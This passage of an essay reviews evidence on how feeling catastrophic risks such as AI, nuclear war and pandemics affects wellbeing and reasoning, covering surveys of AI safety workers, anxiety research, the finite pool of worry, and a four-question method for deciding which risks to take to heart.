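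The person can then change the probability to see whether it affects their choice. If the chance of an accident were 0.1% and closing the laboratories still removed 60% of it, closure would prevent 6,000 expected deaths and cause 50,000. At 10%, it would prevent 600,000. Someone who wants to close the laboratories in all three cases isn't using the probability, unless they have another reason, such as a lack of public consent. But if a precaution is cheap and the harm it guards against is enormous, the right choice may be the same at every plausible probability.

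Sunstein accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, it may make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. That rule gives little help here, and even very rough probabilities are more useful. Closing the laboratories still leaves some chance of an accident, perhaps in another country, so 10 million people could die either way.

The third question matters most to someone who is frightened and wants to act immediately. After the September 2001 attacks, some Americans bought gas masks and asked their doctors for Cipro, an antibiotic against anthrax. A gas mask at the back of a cupboard gives almost no protection against a surprise attack, however likely the attack is and however many people it would kill. Buyers who had written that down might have looked for a precaution that worked.

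## What emotional engagement does to reasoning and work

People who work on catastrophic risks have to think about them most days, often for years, so it matters whether emotional engagement with those risks helps or hinders their reasoning and work. The evidence consists of some first-hand reports, a few surveys, and a large body of research on anxiety, most of it not about catastrophic risk.

### A student who came to feel the risk

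Nathan Barnard ran a university group for effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. His *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* (2023) replies to Carlsmith's essay by describing what happened when his gut-level beliefs came to match his stated ones.

About six months earlier, he had realised at a gut level that he would one day die, probably well before he wanted to. During the same period, he began to feel what he already believed about advanced AI and its existential risk. He became depressed and much less motivated to work, and concern for his own survival replaced his wish to help others. He thought less clearly in general and became substantially worse at judging which of the world's problems most deserved attention. He deferred his exams, expected a somewhat lower degree mark, and failed to run his group well.

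He also benefited by examining his beliefs about AI risk much more closely and engaging deeply with some philosophical questions. Overall, though, he expected the change to have substantially reduced both his satisfaction with life and the good he did for others.

Barnard gives three reasons why other people might fare better. He had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He was going through other difficulties at the time. He also had a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person goes over distressing thoughts again and again. He advises almost everyone with that history not to try to feel unpleasant beliefs they hold only intellectually.

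The cause is uncertain in his account for another reason. He came to feel his own mortality and the risk from AI at the same time, and feeling his mortality could alone explain his turn towards self-preservation. Depression could explain much of the rest, since it commonly reduces motivation and makes it hard to concentrate or decide. If depression caused most of the harm, a person who felt the risk without becoming depressed might be harmed much less.

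People may not be able to tell in advance whether they will be afraid when they come close to death. Barnard read many accounts by people who had, and found that some were afraid and others weren't. Charles de Gaulle, for example, recalled not fearing death after he was shot as a young officer in the First World War.

In the comments, Carlsmith replied that how to handle gut reactions in practice is a separate question from which gut reactions would track the truth, and that both deserve attention. Barnard agreed that a person would ideally do well on both. He thought his views on AI safety had become somewhat better, but that the small benefit wasn't worth the loss of productivity and general reasoning ability. In a later comment he wrote that, all things considered, feeling his beliefs had made him worse at forming true ones. Both statements can be true if he gained insight into AI safety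 while thinking less clearly about everything else. But he was judging his own reasoning at a time when he says it was impaired, and nobody else compared its quality before and after.

Another reader knew of people whose mental health had suffered badly from taking in pessimistic beliefs about AI, but didn't know what to recommend. Avoiding such beliefs for the sake of one's mood seemed bad, and so did being fully in touch with the danger. Barnard suggested that some people who can act on a belief without feeling it should do so, as he had decided to do with certain other topics. He said he wasn't asking anyone to change their beliefs.

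A third reader thought the right balance depends on a person's role. Someone trying to produce bold new ideas may benefit from feeling more confident than the evidence warrants, whereas someone who advises others needs accurate probabilities and has less freedom to adjust their feelings to stay motivated. Motivation also differs between people. The professional in *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* had the opposite problem from Barnard and found it hard to be motivated by a risk they accepted but did not feel.

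### A survey of people in high-impact work

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists consider important. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, presented the results on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on such problems. About 52% of respondents said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list, and 54% picked anxiety or worry around their work. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

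Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. In describing the sample, Greenberg did not say how his team had found it, and people with psychological difficulties may have been more willing to take part. Even if the respondents were a random sample, a figure of 52% from 80 people would be consistent with a true share of about 41% to 63%.

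The survey also provides little evidence about the effect of feeling a risk. The most common difficulties also occur in many other demanding jobs: trouble switching off after work (68%), impostor syndrome (60%), meaning a secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, and burnout (59%). The answers closest to feeling a catastrophe as real were less common, with 29% choosing hopelessness or depression and 22% choosing fear of death, their own or other people's. Guilt (56%) could fit either group. A person may feel guilty about resting because they believe lives depend on their work, or because their colleagues stay late.

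Some of the feelings that come with this work are pleasant. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, remembers feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and had a chance to help. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this was common. They said it can be followed by a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. One survey respondent had swung between frantic overwork and deep burnout. Others said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple of them complained that a question about harm to their mental health gave them no way to report an improvement.

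A writer on the EA Forum, a forum for effective altruists, used these results to argue that AI safety loses a good deal of work to poor mental health. The writer asked an AI model, Claude Fable 5, for an estimate of the loss. The estimate was 6–7% of the field's output, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 3% and 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning but guessed that the real loss was larger. The figure is a rough guess, because nobody has measured the field's output, let alone what it would have been if everyone were well.

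One reader pointed out that stress and hard work can have the same cause. Believing that the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping may lead someone to change careers and work long hours, and may also make them anxious. If they stopped believing this, they might feel better but also leave the field, which would then lose far more than 7% of their output.

### Whether the risk or the job is to blame

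The people in the survey might be struggling because they think about catastrophes, or because they are ambitious young people in competitive jobs. Bene, a commenter from outside the field, argued that the second explanation deserves more weight and compared the survey with figures a chatbot had found for early-career academics.

| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
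| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder; in another study, 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely during the COVID pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% reported symptoms of a depressive disorder; in another study, 24% had clinically significant symptoms |
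| Thinking of leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health concerns |

Bene noted that people in AI safety have a reason to prefer the first explanation, because it is flattering to think that their suffering comes from the exceptional importance of their work. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* also warns against treating the field as exceptional. It points out that burnout is widespread among health workers, teachers and librarians, and that involvement in effective altruism appears to be good for many people's mental health.

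The comparison is loose because the questions differ. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than meeting the threshold for clinical symptoms, so the 54% and the 17% don't show that people working on global risks are three times as anxious. The academic figures also come from several surveys, ranging from one of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin to one of 7,600 postdocs worldwide.

Another commenter replied that academia is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and too many graduates competing for them. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are as distressed as academics, something other than those pressures must be the cause. The commenter suggested the accumulated strain of working on potential catastrophes.

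Bene answered that AI safety has many of the same pressures. People who run its training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, while the field had an estimated 1,100 full-time positions the year before. Many fellowships last only a few months, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that temporary work is common. MATS, a well-known programme, followed up 18 researchers five months after their funding extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Bene acknowledged that some fellowships pay well, and that none of this shows that existential risk contributes little to the distress.

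Evidence from Australia and New Zealand fits Bene's account. According to the survey *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*, 83% of respondents in those countries at least sometimes had negative emotions such as self-doubt about their careers in AI safety. It also found that a shortage of jobs and money held people back, especially in governance. Someone who doubts they will ever find a job in the field can feel lonely and inadequate whatever they believe about catastrophic risk.

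The reply is right about a weak point in Bene's argument, since two groups can have the same rate of anxiety for different reasons. But it relies on AI safety workers having secure jobs, which seems to be false for many of them. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence about how much distress comes from the risk.

### What brief alarm does to thinking

Laboratory research on anxiety avoids the problem of separating the risk from the job, because its participants don't have such a job. Much of it tests attentional control theory, which the psychologist Michael Eysenck and his colleagues proposed in 2007. According to the theory, as described in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, anxiety shifts attention away from a person's goals and towards whatever stands out, especially threats. This should mainly affect inhibition (ignoring distractions) and shifting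 (moving attention between tasks).

The theory distinguishes effectiveness, or how well a person does a task, from efficiency, or how much effort or time it takes. An anxious person can often do as well as a calm one by trying harder. For example, an analyst frightened by a report on bioweapons might still produce a sound summary of it, but take all day instead of the morning. Supporters of the theory now consider a single, general idea of efficiency too simple, according to *Trait Anxiety, Emotion Regulation, and Metacognitive Beliefs*.

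The best way to test whether anxiety impairs thinking is to induce anxiety in a randomized experiment. In *Verbal and Visuospatial Working Memory Performance During the CO2 Challenge*, Dunger, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had volunteers breathe air containing 7.5% carbon dioxide, which makes most people anxious within minutes. Each volunteer took standard working memory tests under the gas and under a placebo, in random order. The gas lowered performance on spatial tasks and accuracy on demanding verbal tasks. It also increased effort and reduced efficiency on every task, including those where accuracy did not fall.

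This design can show causation because the same people did worse under the gas. However, carbon dioxide makes people breathless, which could distract them even without fear. The anxiety was also unrelated to the tasks, so it is unclear whether fear of a pandemic would affect reasoning about pandemics in the same way.

Other ways of inducing anxiety have given less consistent results. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a 2013 review of experiments in which people expected an electric shock, reports that the threat impaired tasks in which people had to hold on to some information while new information kept arriving, but did not affect digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back. Threatening pictures and painfully cold water did reduce the amount people could hold in mind. In a 2024 experiment with soldiers, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses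 to acute stress and uncertainty*, the threat of shock did not affect how well they recognised objects or oriented themselves. But the threat had barely raised their stress, so the result is weak evidence about people who are really frightened.

A 2026 experiment, reported in *When Threat Comes from Within*, comes closer to the feelings at issue here because it tested the anticipation of something bad. People explored a virtual mansion and earned points by remembering letters while judging whether numbers were odd or even. In some conditions they expected a sudden scream or the loss of their points. The paper presents its results as the first evidence that anticipatory emotion impairs working memory. But the players expected the scream within moments, whereas someone who fears a war this century may feel no immediate threat.

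These experiments suggest that a person who has just read alarming news should put off complicated reasoning if they can, because brief alarm seems most likely to impair the abilities such reasoning requires. But alarm may not always do harm. Some researchers think people perform best under moderate stress, and at least one experiment found that mild stress improved working memory.

### Chronic worry and anxiety disorders

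A person who works on catastrophic risks for years is more likely to have a lasting tendency to worry than to feel constant alarm. Researchers can't assign such a tendency at random, so they compare people who already differ in it. The largest review of anxiety and working memory, by the psychologist Tim Moran, covered 177 samples and 22,061 people. It found that people who reported more anxiety had somewhat poorer working memory, but that anxiety induced in the laboratory, for example with emotional films, had no consistent effect.

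Lukasik, Waris and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance*, gave ten memory tests to 503 American adults, leaving out anyone with more than mild depressive symptoms. They found weaker links than Moran did and concluded that working memory is fairly robust against ordinary variation in anxiety. Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning*, pooled 223 studies of people who worry about the future or dwell on the past. They looked at executive functioning, the ability to control one's attention and thoughts. Researchers usually measure it with tasks in which people must ignore distractions or switch between rules.

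For comparison, the table expresses all the results as correlations. The conversions from group differences are approximate.

| What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-reported worry or rumination and executive functioning (Lopez and colleagues) | −0.07 |
| Anxiety and working memory in adults without depression (Lukasik and colleagues) | −0.06 to −0.13, depending on the kind of task |
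| Anxiety and working memory, 177 samples (Moran) | −0.16, from a difference of 0.33 standard deviations |
| Anxiety about mathematics and working memory, 66 samples | −0.17 |
| High or low anxiety and attentional control, 58 studies | −0.28, from a difference of 0.58 standard deviations |
| Anxiety disorder or none and working memory, 82 people | −0.31 to −0.37, from a difference of 0.65 to 0.80 standard deviations |

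A correlation of −0.16 means that differences in anxiety account for less than 3% of the differences in people's scores. Anxiety's link with attentional control is stronger, partly because many of the studies of that link compared very anxious people with very calm ones. The anxious groups were slower but not less accurate, as the theory predicts. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* cites this result as support for the view that anxiety reduces efficiency more than effectiveness.

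The figure for mathematics comes from *Working Memory and Its Mediating Role*, which pooled results from 16,589 people. The figure is relevant because anxiety about mathematics, like anxiety about nuclear war, concerns a particular subject. The correlation was about the same size as the one Moran found for general anxiety, so these studies provide no evidence that fear of a particular subject harms thinking more than general anxiety does.

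People with anxiety disorders had the largest deficits, according to a study listed in *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders* that compared 58 patients who had social anxiety, panic disorder or generalised anxiety with 24 healthy people. A study this small gives only a rough estimate, and the patients may have differed from the healthy people in sleep, medication or depression as well as in anxiety. It would be a mistake to apply the result to the people in Greenberg's survey, because few of them appeared to have a disorder.

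None of these comparisons can show that worry impairs thinking, because people who find it hard to control their attention may have more trouble putting a worry aside. Stout, Shackman and colleagues (2014), in *Worry is Associated with Impaired Gating of Threat from Working Memory*, found that people who worry more are worse at keeping irrelevant threats out of working memory, which could be a cause or a result of their worry.

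Studies that follow people over time can at least show which comes first. Lopez and colleagues tested whether worry predicts later executive functioning after controlling for earlier functioning. The partial correlation, based on only 503 people, was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.00), so there may be a small effect or none. The link between worry and mood was clearer. Symptoms of depression and anxiety predicted more worry and rumination later (0.17), and worry and rumination predicted more symptoms later (0.11). If each makes the other worse, a person can get stuck in a loop, which would fit Barnard's account of rumination and depression. But other causes, such as a stressful year, could produce the same pattern.

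The small effects in these tests seem to conflict with a survey in which half the respondents say that psychological difficulties hurt their work, but both could be right. An anxious person can make a special effort for the few minutes a memory test lasts, but may not manage it for a whole week. Tests also measure what people can do when asked to concentrate, so they don't capture the mornings lost to reading the news or the weeks when a person can't bring themselves to start. Most of the losses Barnard listed were of this kind, and concerned his mood, motivation and exams more than his ability to reason. Survey respondents may also blame their feelings for delays that have other causes.

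Research on the effects of frightening news is particularly scarce. *The Influence of Media Exposure on Anxiety and Working Memory*, a study of Italy's COVID lockdown, notes that very little is known about how anxiety from heavy media exposure affects thinking.

### Climate anxiety

Researchers have studied anxiety about climate change more than anxiety about any other global risk. In 2021, Hickman, Marks and colleagues published *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. The second figure is close to the 52% in Greenberg's survey. Few of these young people can have worked on climate change for a living, so the result suggests that people can feel impaired by a global risk without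 having a demanding job in the field. But the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of what caused their difficulties, and did not test how well they functioned.

Anxiety may also lead people to act. Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries for *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*. People with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing in 31 of the countries, did more for the environment in everyday life in 24, and were more involved in activism in 12. An earlier American study by Clayton and Karazsia, who developed a widely used questionnaire on climate anxiety, found no correlation between climate anxiety and behaviour.

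The link between climate anxiety and environmental action may weaken as the anxiety becomes more frequent. Heeren, Mouguiama-Daouda and Contreras (2022) surveyed 2,080 French speakers in Europe and Africa for *On climate anxiety and the threat it may pose to daily life functioning and adaptation*. About 12% often experienced climate anxiety, and 21% reported consequences for their daily lives, such as difficulty working or socialising. More anxious people did more for the environment, but the link was weaker among those who were often anxious. This fits the idea that some worry prompts people to act but a great deal of it paralyses them.

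All four studies measured anxiety and its supposed effects at about the same time, so they can't show that anxiety caused either the impairment or the action. Activists hear more about droughts and floods than other people, and this could make them more anxious. An anxious temperament may cause both worry about the climate and trouble at work. The surveys also counted what people did, which doesn't show how effective it was, since a person can march often for a policy that achieves little.

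### Separating the feeling from the job

A survey could begin to separate the effects of the risk from those of the job by comparing people in similarly secure jobs who work on different subjects. Suppose researchers asked them all whether psychological difficulties hurt their work and got these hypothetical results.

| Field | Secure job | Insecure job |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 40% | 55% |
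| Other demanding research | 35% | 50% |

Job insecurity would then be associated with a difference of 15 percentage points in either field, and the subject of the work with a difference of five points at either level of job security. Greenberg's survey has no comparison group, and Bene's figures for academics aren't broken down by job security, so neither provides the figures for such a table. Even a complete table would leave doubt about whether the subject causes the anxiety, because people who choose to work on catastrophes may have been more anxious to begin with. The researchers would also have to ask separately about fear of the risk and fear of losing one's job, because the phrase "anxiety or worry around their work" covers both.

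An experiment could address these doubts by randomly assigning people who already work on AI safety to two groups. Both would read the same facts about a possible catastrophe, but only one would spend some weeks imagining it in detail. Random assignment would spread people with temporary contracts or anxious temperaments roughly evenly between the groups. The researchers could first check that the exercise had made the risk feel more real, then compare the groups' sleep, motivation and completed work. They could also ask everyone to rank research proposals, and have judges assess the reasoning without knowing who was in which group. Given Barnard's experience, they should exclude people with a history of obsessive rumination and stop if participants become depressed.

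Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing survey. It would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Moran's, and about 800 in each if the true effect were as small as the correlation that Lopez and colleagues found. The larger number may be more than the field could supply.

Programmes that rank applicants for funding create a comparison similar to assigning people to insecure jobs at random, which would be unfair. Applicants just above the cut-off probably differ little from those just below it, except that they have an income for the next six months. If both groups feel the risk equally but only those without funding struggle to work, insecurity is the more likely cause. Researchers would have to keep in touch with everyone who left the field, since those worst affected may leave first.

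## Choosing which risks to take to heart

Few people can dwell on every possible catastrophe, so those who worry about several tend to feel some and consider the rest only analytically. Some people choose deliberately. Nathan Barnard's health and work suffered after he came to feel the risk from AI. In the comments under *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, he says he has decided not to engage at gut level with animal welfare or s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He also knows people who reacted to nuclear risk much as he reacted to AI.

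Michelle Hutchinson, who belongs to the same effective altruism movement, has written that she is wary of dwelling on her feelings about the end of the world because she fears it could permanently damage her ability to work and enjoy life, though she isn't sure how realistic this is. When she reasons about AI, she thinks of the value that trillions of years could hold, but her feelings are mostly about her son, who might not live to grow up. She still wants to know the probabilities and understand in concrete terms how the future might go. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it.

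Barnard chose not to feel s-risks, but Hutchinson goes further and has hardly looked into whether AI might cause them, because she can't bear to think of her son suffering without end. Someone can estimate a risk accurately without feeling it, but if they avoid learning about it, they have to rely on someone else's estimate or go without one.

Other people choose a problem by reasoning and then look for a feeling to go with it. Michel, a writer on the EA Forum, compares emotion to a car's accelerator and careful reasoning to its steering wheel. One reader of Michel's essay worried that people would drift towards projects that inspire pleasant feelings, such as awe at the future, and away from distressing ones, such as work on suffering. In response, someone agreed and recommended ranking problems pragmatically first, then studying the most important one and looking for parts of it that are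 moving. Someone who chose to work on preventing pandemics might then think about the people a virus would kill as well as the stages at which one could stop it.

### Whether worry has to be rationed

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that more worry about one threat leaves less for others, so people would need to choose carefully which risks to worry about. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, describe the first experiment on it, which included only 14 farmers. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty. Supporters also point out that the share of Americans who considered climate change very serious fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, during the financial crisis, but politicians also changed what they said about the climate in those years, which could have contributed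 to the drop.

The rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry about one risk spreads to others. In a 1983 study, Johnson and Tversky found that reading about one cause of death made people think other causes were more common too. If worry spreads, someone who takes pandemics to heart may come to dread nuclear war as well.

The COVID pandemic let researchers compare the two hypotheses, because it gave billions of people something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after about three months of lockdown in Britain,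 55% of respondents considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID. Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

The survey measured beliefs about seriousness, and a person can believe climate change is serious without feeling worried. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China about worry itself. As attention to COVID and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early poster on the project, reports that when a person's worry about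 COVID rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. The pandemic's effect on climate worry was small. In the regressions published with the preprint of the same title, worry about the climate rose with COVID cases only about a sixth as steeply as worry about the economy, which the pandemic was directly harming.

Studies of Twitter suggest the opposite. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that on days with more COVID cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the work to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It used three standard word lists to measure emotion and controlled for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and political events. Fear and anxiety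 in climate tweets still fell when COVID surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

The fall in fearful tweets is real, but it doesn't show that anyone worried less. If 40 of 100 people who post about climate change sound anxious, and 20 of those 40 start posting about COVID instead, the anxious share falls from 40% to 25% even if everyone worries about the climate as much as before. The title of a university announcement, Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), therefore claims more than tweets can establish. Tweets are good evidence of what people discuss, but surveys that follow the same people are better evidence of how much they worry.

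Even so, survey results are mixed. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed 7,998 Norwegians and found that climate worry fell slightly between January 2020 and January 2021. If one worry had displaced the other, climate worry should have fallen more among people who worried more about infection, but it did not. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that people in 28 European countries who feared COVID more were also more concerned about the climate.

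Worry followed a similar pattern in wartime Ukraine. For *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. This survey and the European one can't show that one worry caused another, because some people worry more than others about everything. Ekinci and Van Lange avoided this problem by randomly assigning 402 British adults to read about either COVID or the history of doors. The COVID text made people more anxious but didn't change what they did or intended to do for the environment.

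The best evidence for displacement comes from Japan. *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (Nakayachi and Nagaya, 2016) compares national surveys of anxiety about 51 hazards from 2008, 2012 and 2015. Ten months after the earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident, people were more anxious about earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but less anxious about 27 other hazards, including global warming, new infectious diseases and food additives. By 2015, anxiety about earthquakes had returned to roughly its earlier level. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their anxiety about the other hazards should have recovered too, but only anxiety about terrorism and plane crashes rose. Nakayachi and Nagaya suggest that a sudden disaster can push other worries aside, while a few quiet years are too undramatic to bring them back. Alternatively, food additives may have seemed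 less important to people who had seen a tsunami kill thousands.

Displacement may also work in only one direction. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Sotis (2023) used ecologists' equations for competing species to analyse surveys from 31 European countries. Growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy. These are national trends, so they don't show what happens in one person's mind.

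Someone who takes pandemics to heart therefore has little reason to fear that they will stop caring about other risks such as nuclear war, but they will probably read and talk about nuclear war less. They need to ration their time and attention more than their worry. If worry does spread, though, taking one risk to heart may make the others more frightening too for a person prone to anxiety.

### Whether fear of an AI catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

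Critics of warnings about AI often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large the impact of those outcomes would be.

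| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | Scale | First test | Repeat with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The −0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, fell just short of significance and did not appear in the larger repeat. In every group of the repeat, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

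This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. But participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas a newspaper editor or a grant-maker has to leave something out. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. A more careful review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that institutions might still shift funding, expertise and regulators' attention towards existential risks.

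It is hard to establish whether talk of existential risk causes such shifts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and that the resulting race made more people worry about catastrophe. In that case, investment and worry would rise together even if neither talk nor worry affected investment.

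### What people avoid without deciding to

People don't always choose their feelings about risk as deliberately as Barnard did. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) reports 11 studies with 1,204 people. In most of the studies, people chose between two decks of cards. If they chose the first, they were asked to look at a photograph of a stranger and share that person's feelings. If they chose the second, they were usually asked to stay detached and describe what they saw. Neither choice committed them to helping anyone. On average, people chose the empathy deck only about 36% of the time, and they became less willing to choose it as the task went on.

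People avoided empathy even when the stranger looked happy, so the pain of sharing someone's suffering doesn't fully explain their choice. They also rated the empathy deck as more effortful. In two of the studies, the researchers told some people, whatever their real performance, that they were better at empathy than 95% of others. These people chose the empathy deck about half the time, compared with 22% and 33% of the time among people told they were average at it. The researchers also told the second group that they were excellent at the detached task, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for tasks people think they are good at.

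Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports a follow-up in which people also avoided compassion when it felt like hard work. Photographs of strangers are very different from nuclear war, but if people avoid effort in the same way when they think about catastrophes, they will feel most about the victims they find easiest to imagine. Hutchinson's feelings centre on her son. Animals and people not yet born are much harder to identify with. Someone who feels nothing about s-risks may have judged them unlikely or found them too much work to imagine.

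People also avoid unwelcome information. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited illness, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can show whether they will, but Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Untested people made plans, such as for retirement, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it planned quite differently. A 50% chance should affect a person's plans, even if it is understandable not to want to know when there is no cure, but the untested people seem to have treated it as almost zero. Someone who refuses to read about AI risk can make the same mistake of planning as if the risk were almost zero.

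People feel more strongly about familiar and recent disasters. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans shared 80% fewer Facebook links about climate change as COVID spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. Someone whose concern followed the news might have taken pandemics to heart in 2020, nuclear war when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and AI after the Hugging Face incident in 2026, each time believing they had chosen the most important risk. To check whether their concern follows the news, they can list the risk they felt most strongly in each of the past few years and compare it with that year's headlines.

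### Four questions to ask about each risk

Feeling a risk takes time and can do harm, so it makes sense to ask first whether the feeling would change any decision a person is likely to make. Someone who has already left a career to work on arms control may do nothing differently if they dread nuclear war more. But more dread might get someone else to apply for such a job after two years of meaning to.

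They can then ask whether they already act well without the feeling, which they should judge by what they have done. Someone who resolved in January to give £50 a month to pandemic research, and has done so every month, is acting well on that decision, however little they feel. People who already act well have less to gain from the feeling, as Barnard noted.

A history like Barnard's, or a previous bad reaction to the same subject, is a strong reason not to try to feel a risk. This should usually outweigh the other considerations, because a person who becomes too ill to work can't help with any risk.

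The last question is whether the person can do anything useful. The research on fear appeals found that fear works best when people believe they can act effectively. The risk a person can do the most about may not be the most important one. A nurse can do more to prepare a hospital for an outbreak than to prevent a nuclear war, even if the war would be worse.

All four questions treat feeling as a means to something else, and some people will object to that. One reader of Michel's essay recommended a paper by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argues that anger at an injustice can be apt, or fitting, even when it does no good. Grief might likewise be a fitting response to the possible deaths of billions of people, whether or not it helps anyone. Hutchinson thinks people have a duty to improve the world but not to feel its sadness. A person could accept that grief would be fitting and still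 agree with her, because far more is worth grieving for than anyone could grieve for.

As an invented example, consider a woman who plans for emergencies at a large hospital and worries about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

| Question | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely does she think a global catastrophe is by 2100? | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Would feeling it change a decision? | Probably not, since her only decision is how much to give | Yes, because she keeps postponing the hospital's outbreak plan | Probably not, since she has no AI-related decision to make this year |
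| Does she act well without feeling it? | Yes, she gives monthly to an arms-control group | No, the plan is a year late | Yes, she has written to her representative, as she intended |
| Is she vulnerable? | No more than most people | No, she worked through COVID without lasting distress | Yes, she slept badly for weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| Can she help? | A little, with money | A lot, through her job | A little, as a voter |

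She should take pandemics to heart, although she thinks they are the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe. She could spend an hour picturing a ward with too few beds, in a hospital where she knows the staff, and then start writing the plan. If she hasn't written any of it a month later, the feeling isn't motivating her enough, and a deadline or a colleague's help might work better. She can keep giving money to prevent nuclear war without imagining burning cities.

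Her estimate is highest for AI, but she has the weakest case for taking that risk to heart. If she treats it analytically, she should still update the 5% when she learns something new. Her answers could also change if a government agency offered her a job preparing hospitals for disasters caused by AI, because she would have a large decision to make and could help. Her sleepless weeks would then be a reason to be cautious about taking the risk to heart, and perhaps about accepting the job.

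### Whether selective feeling distorts the ranking

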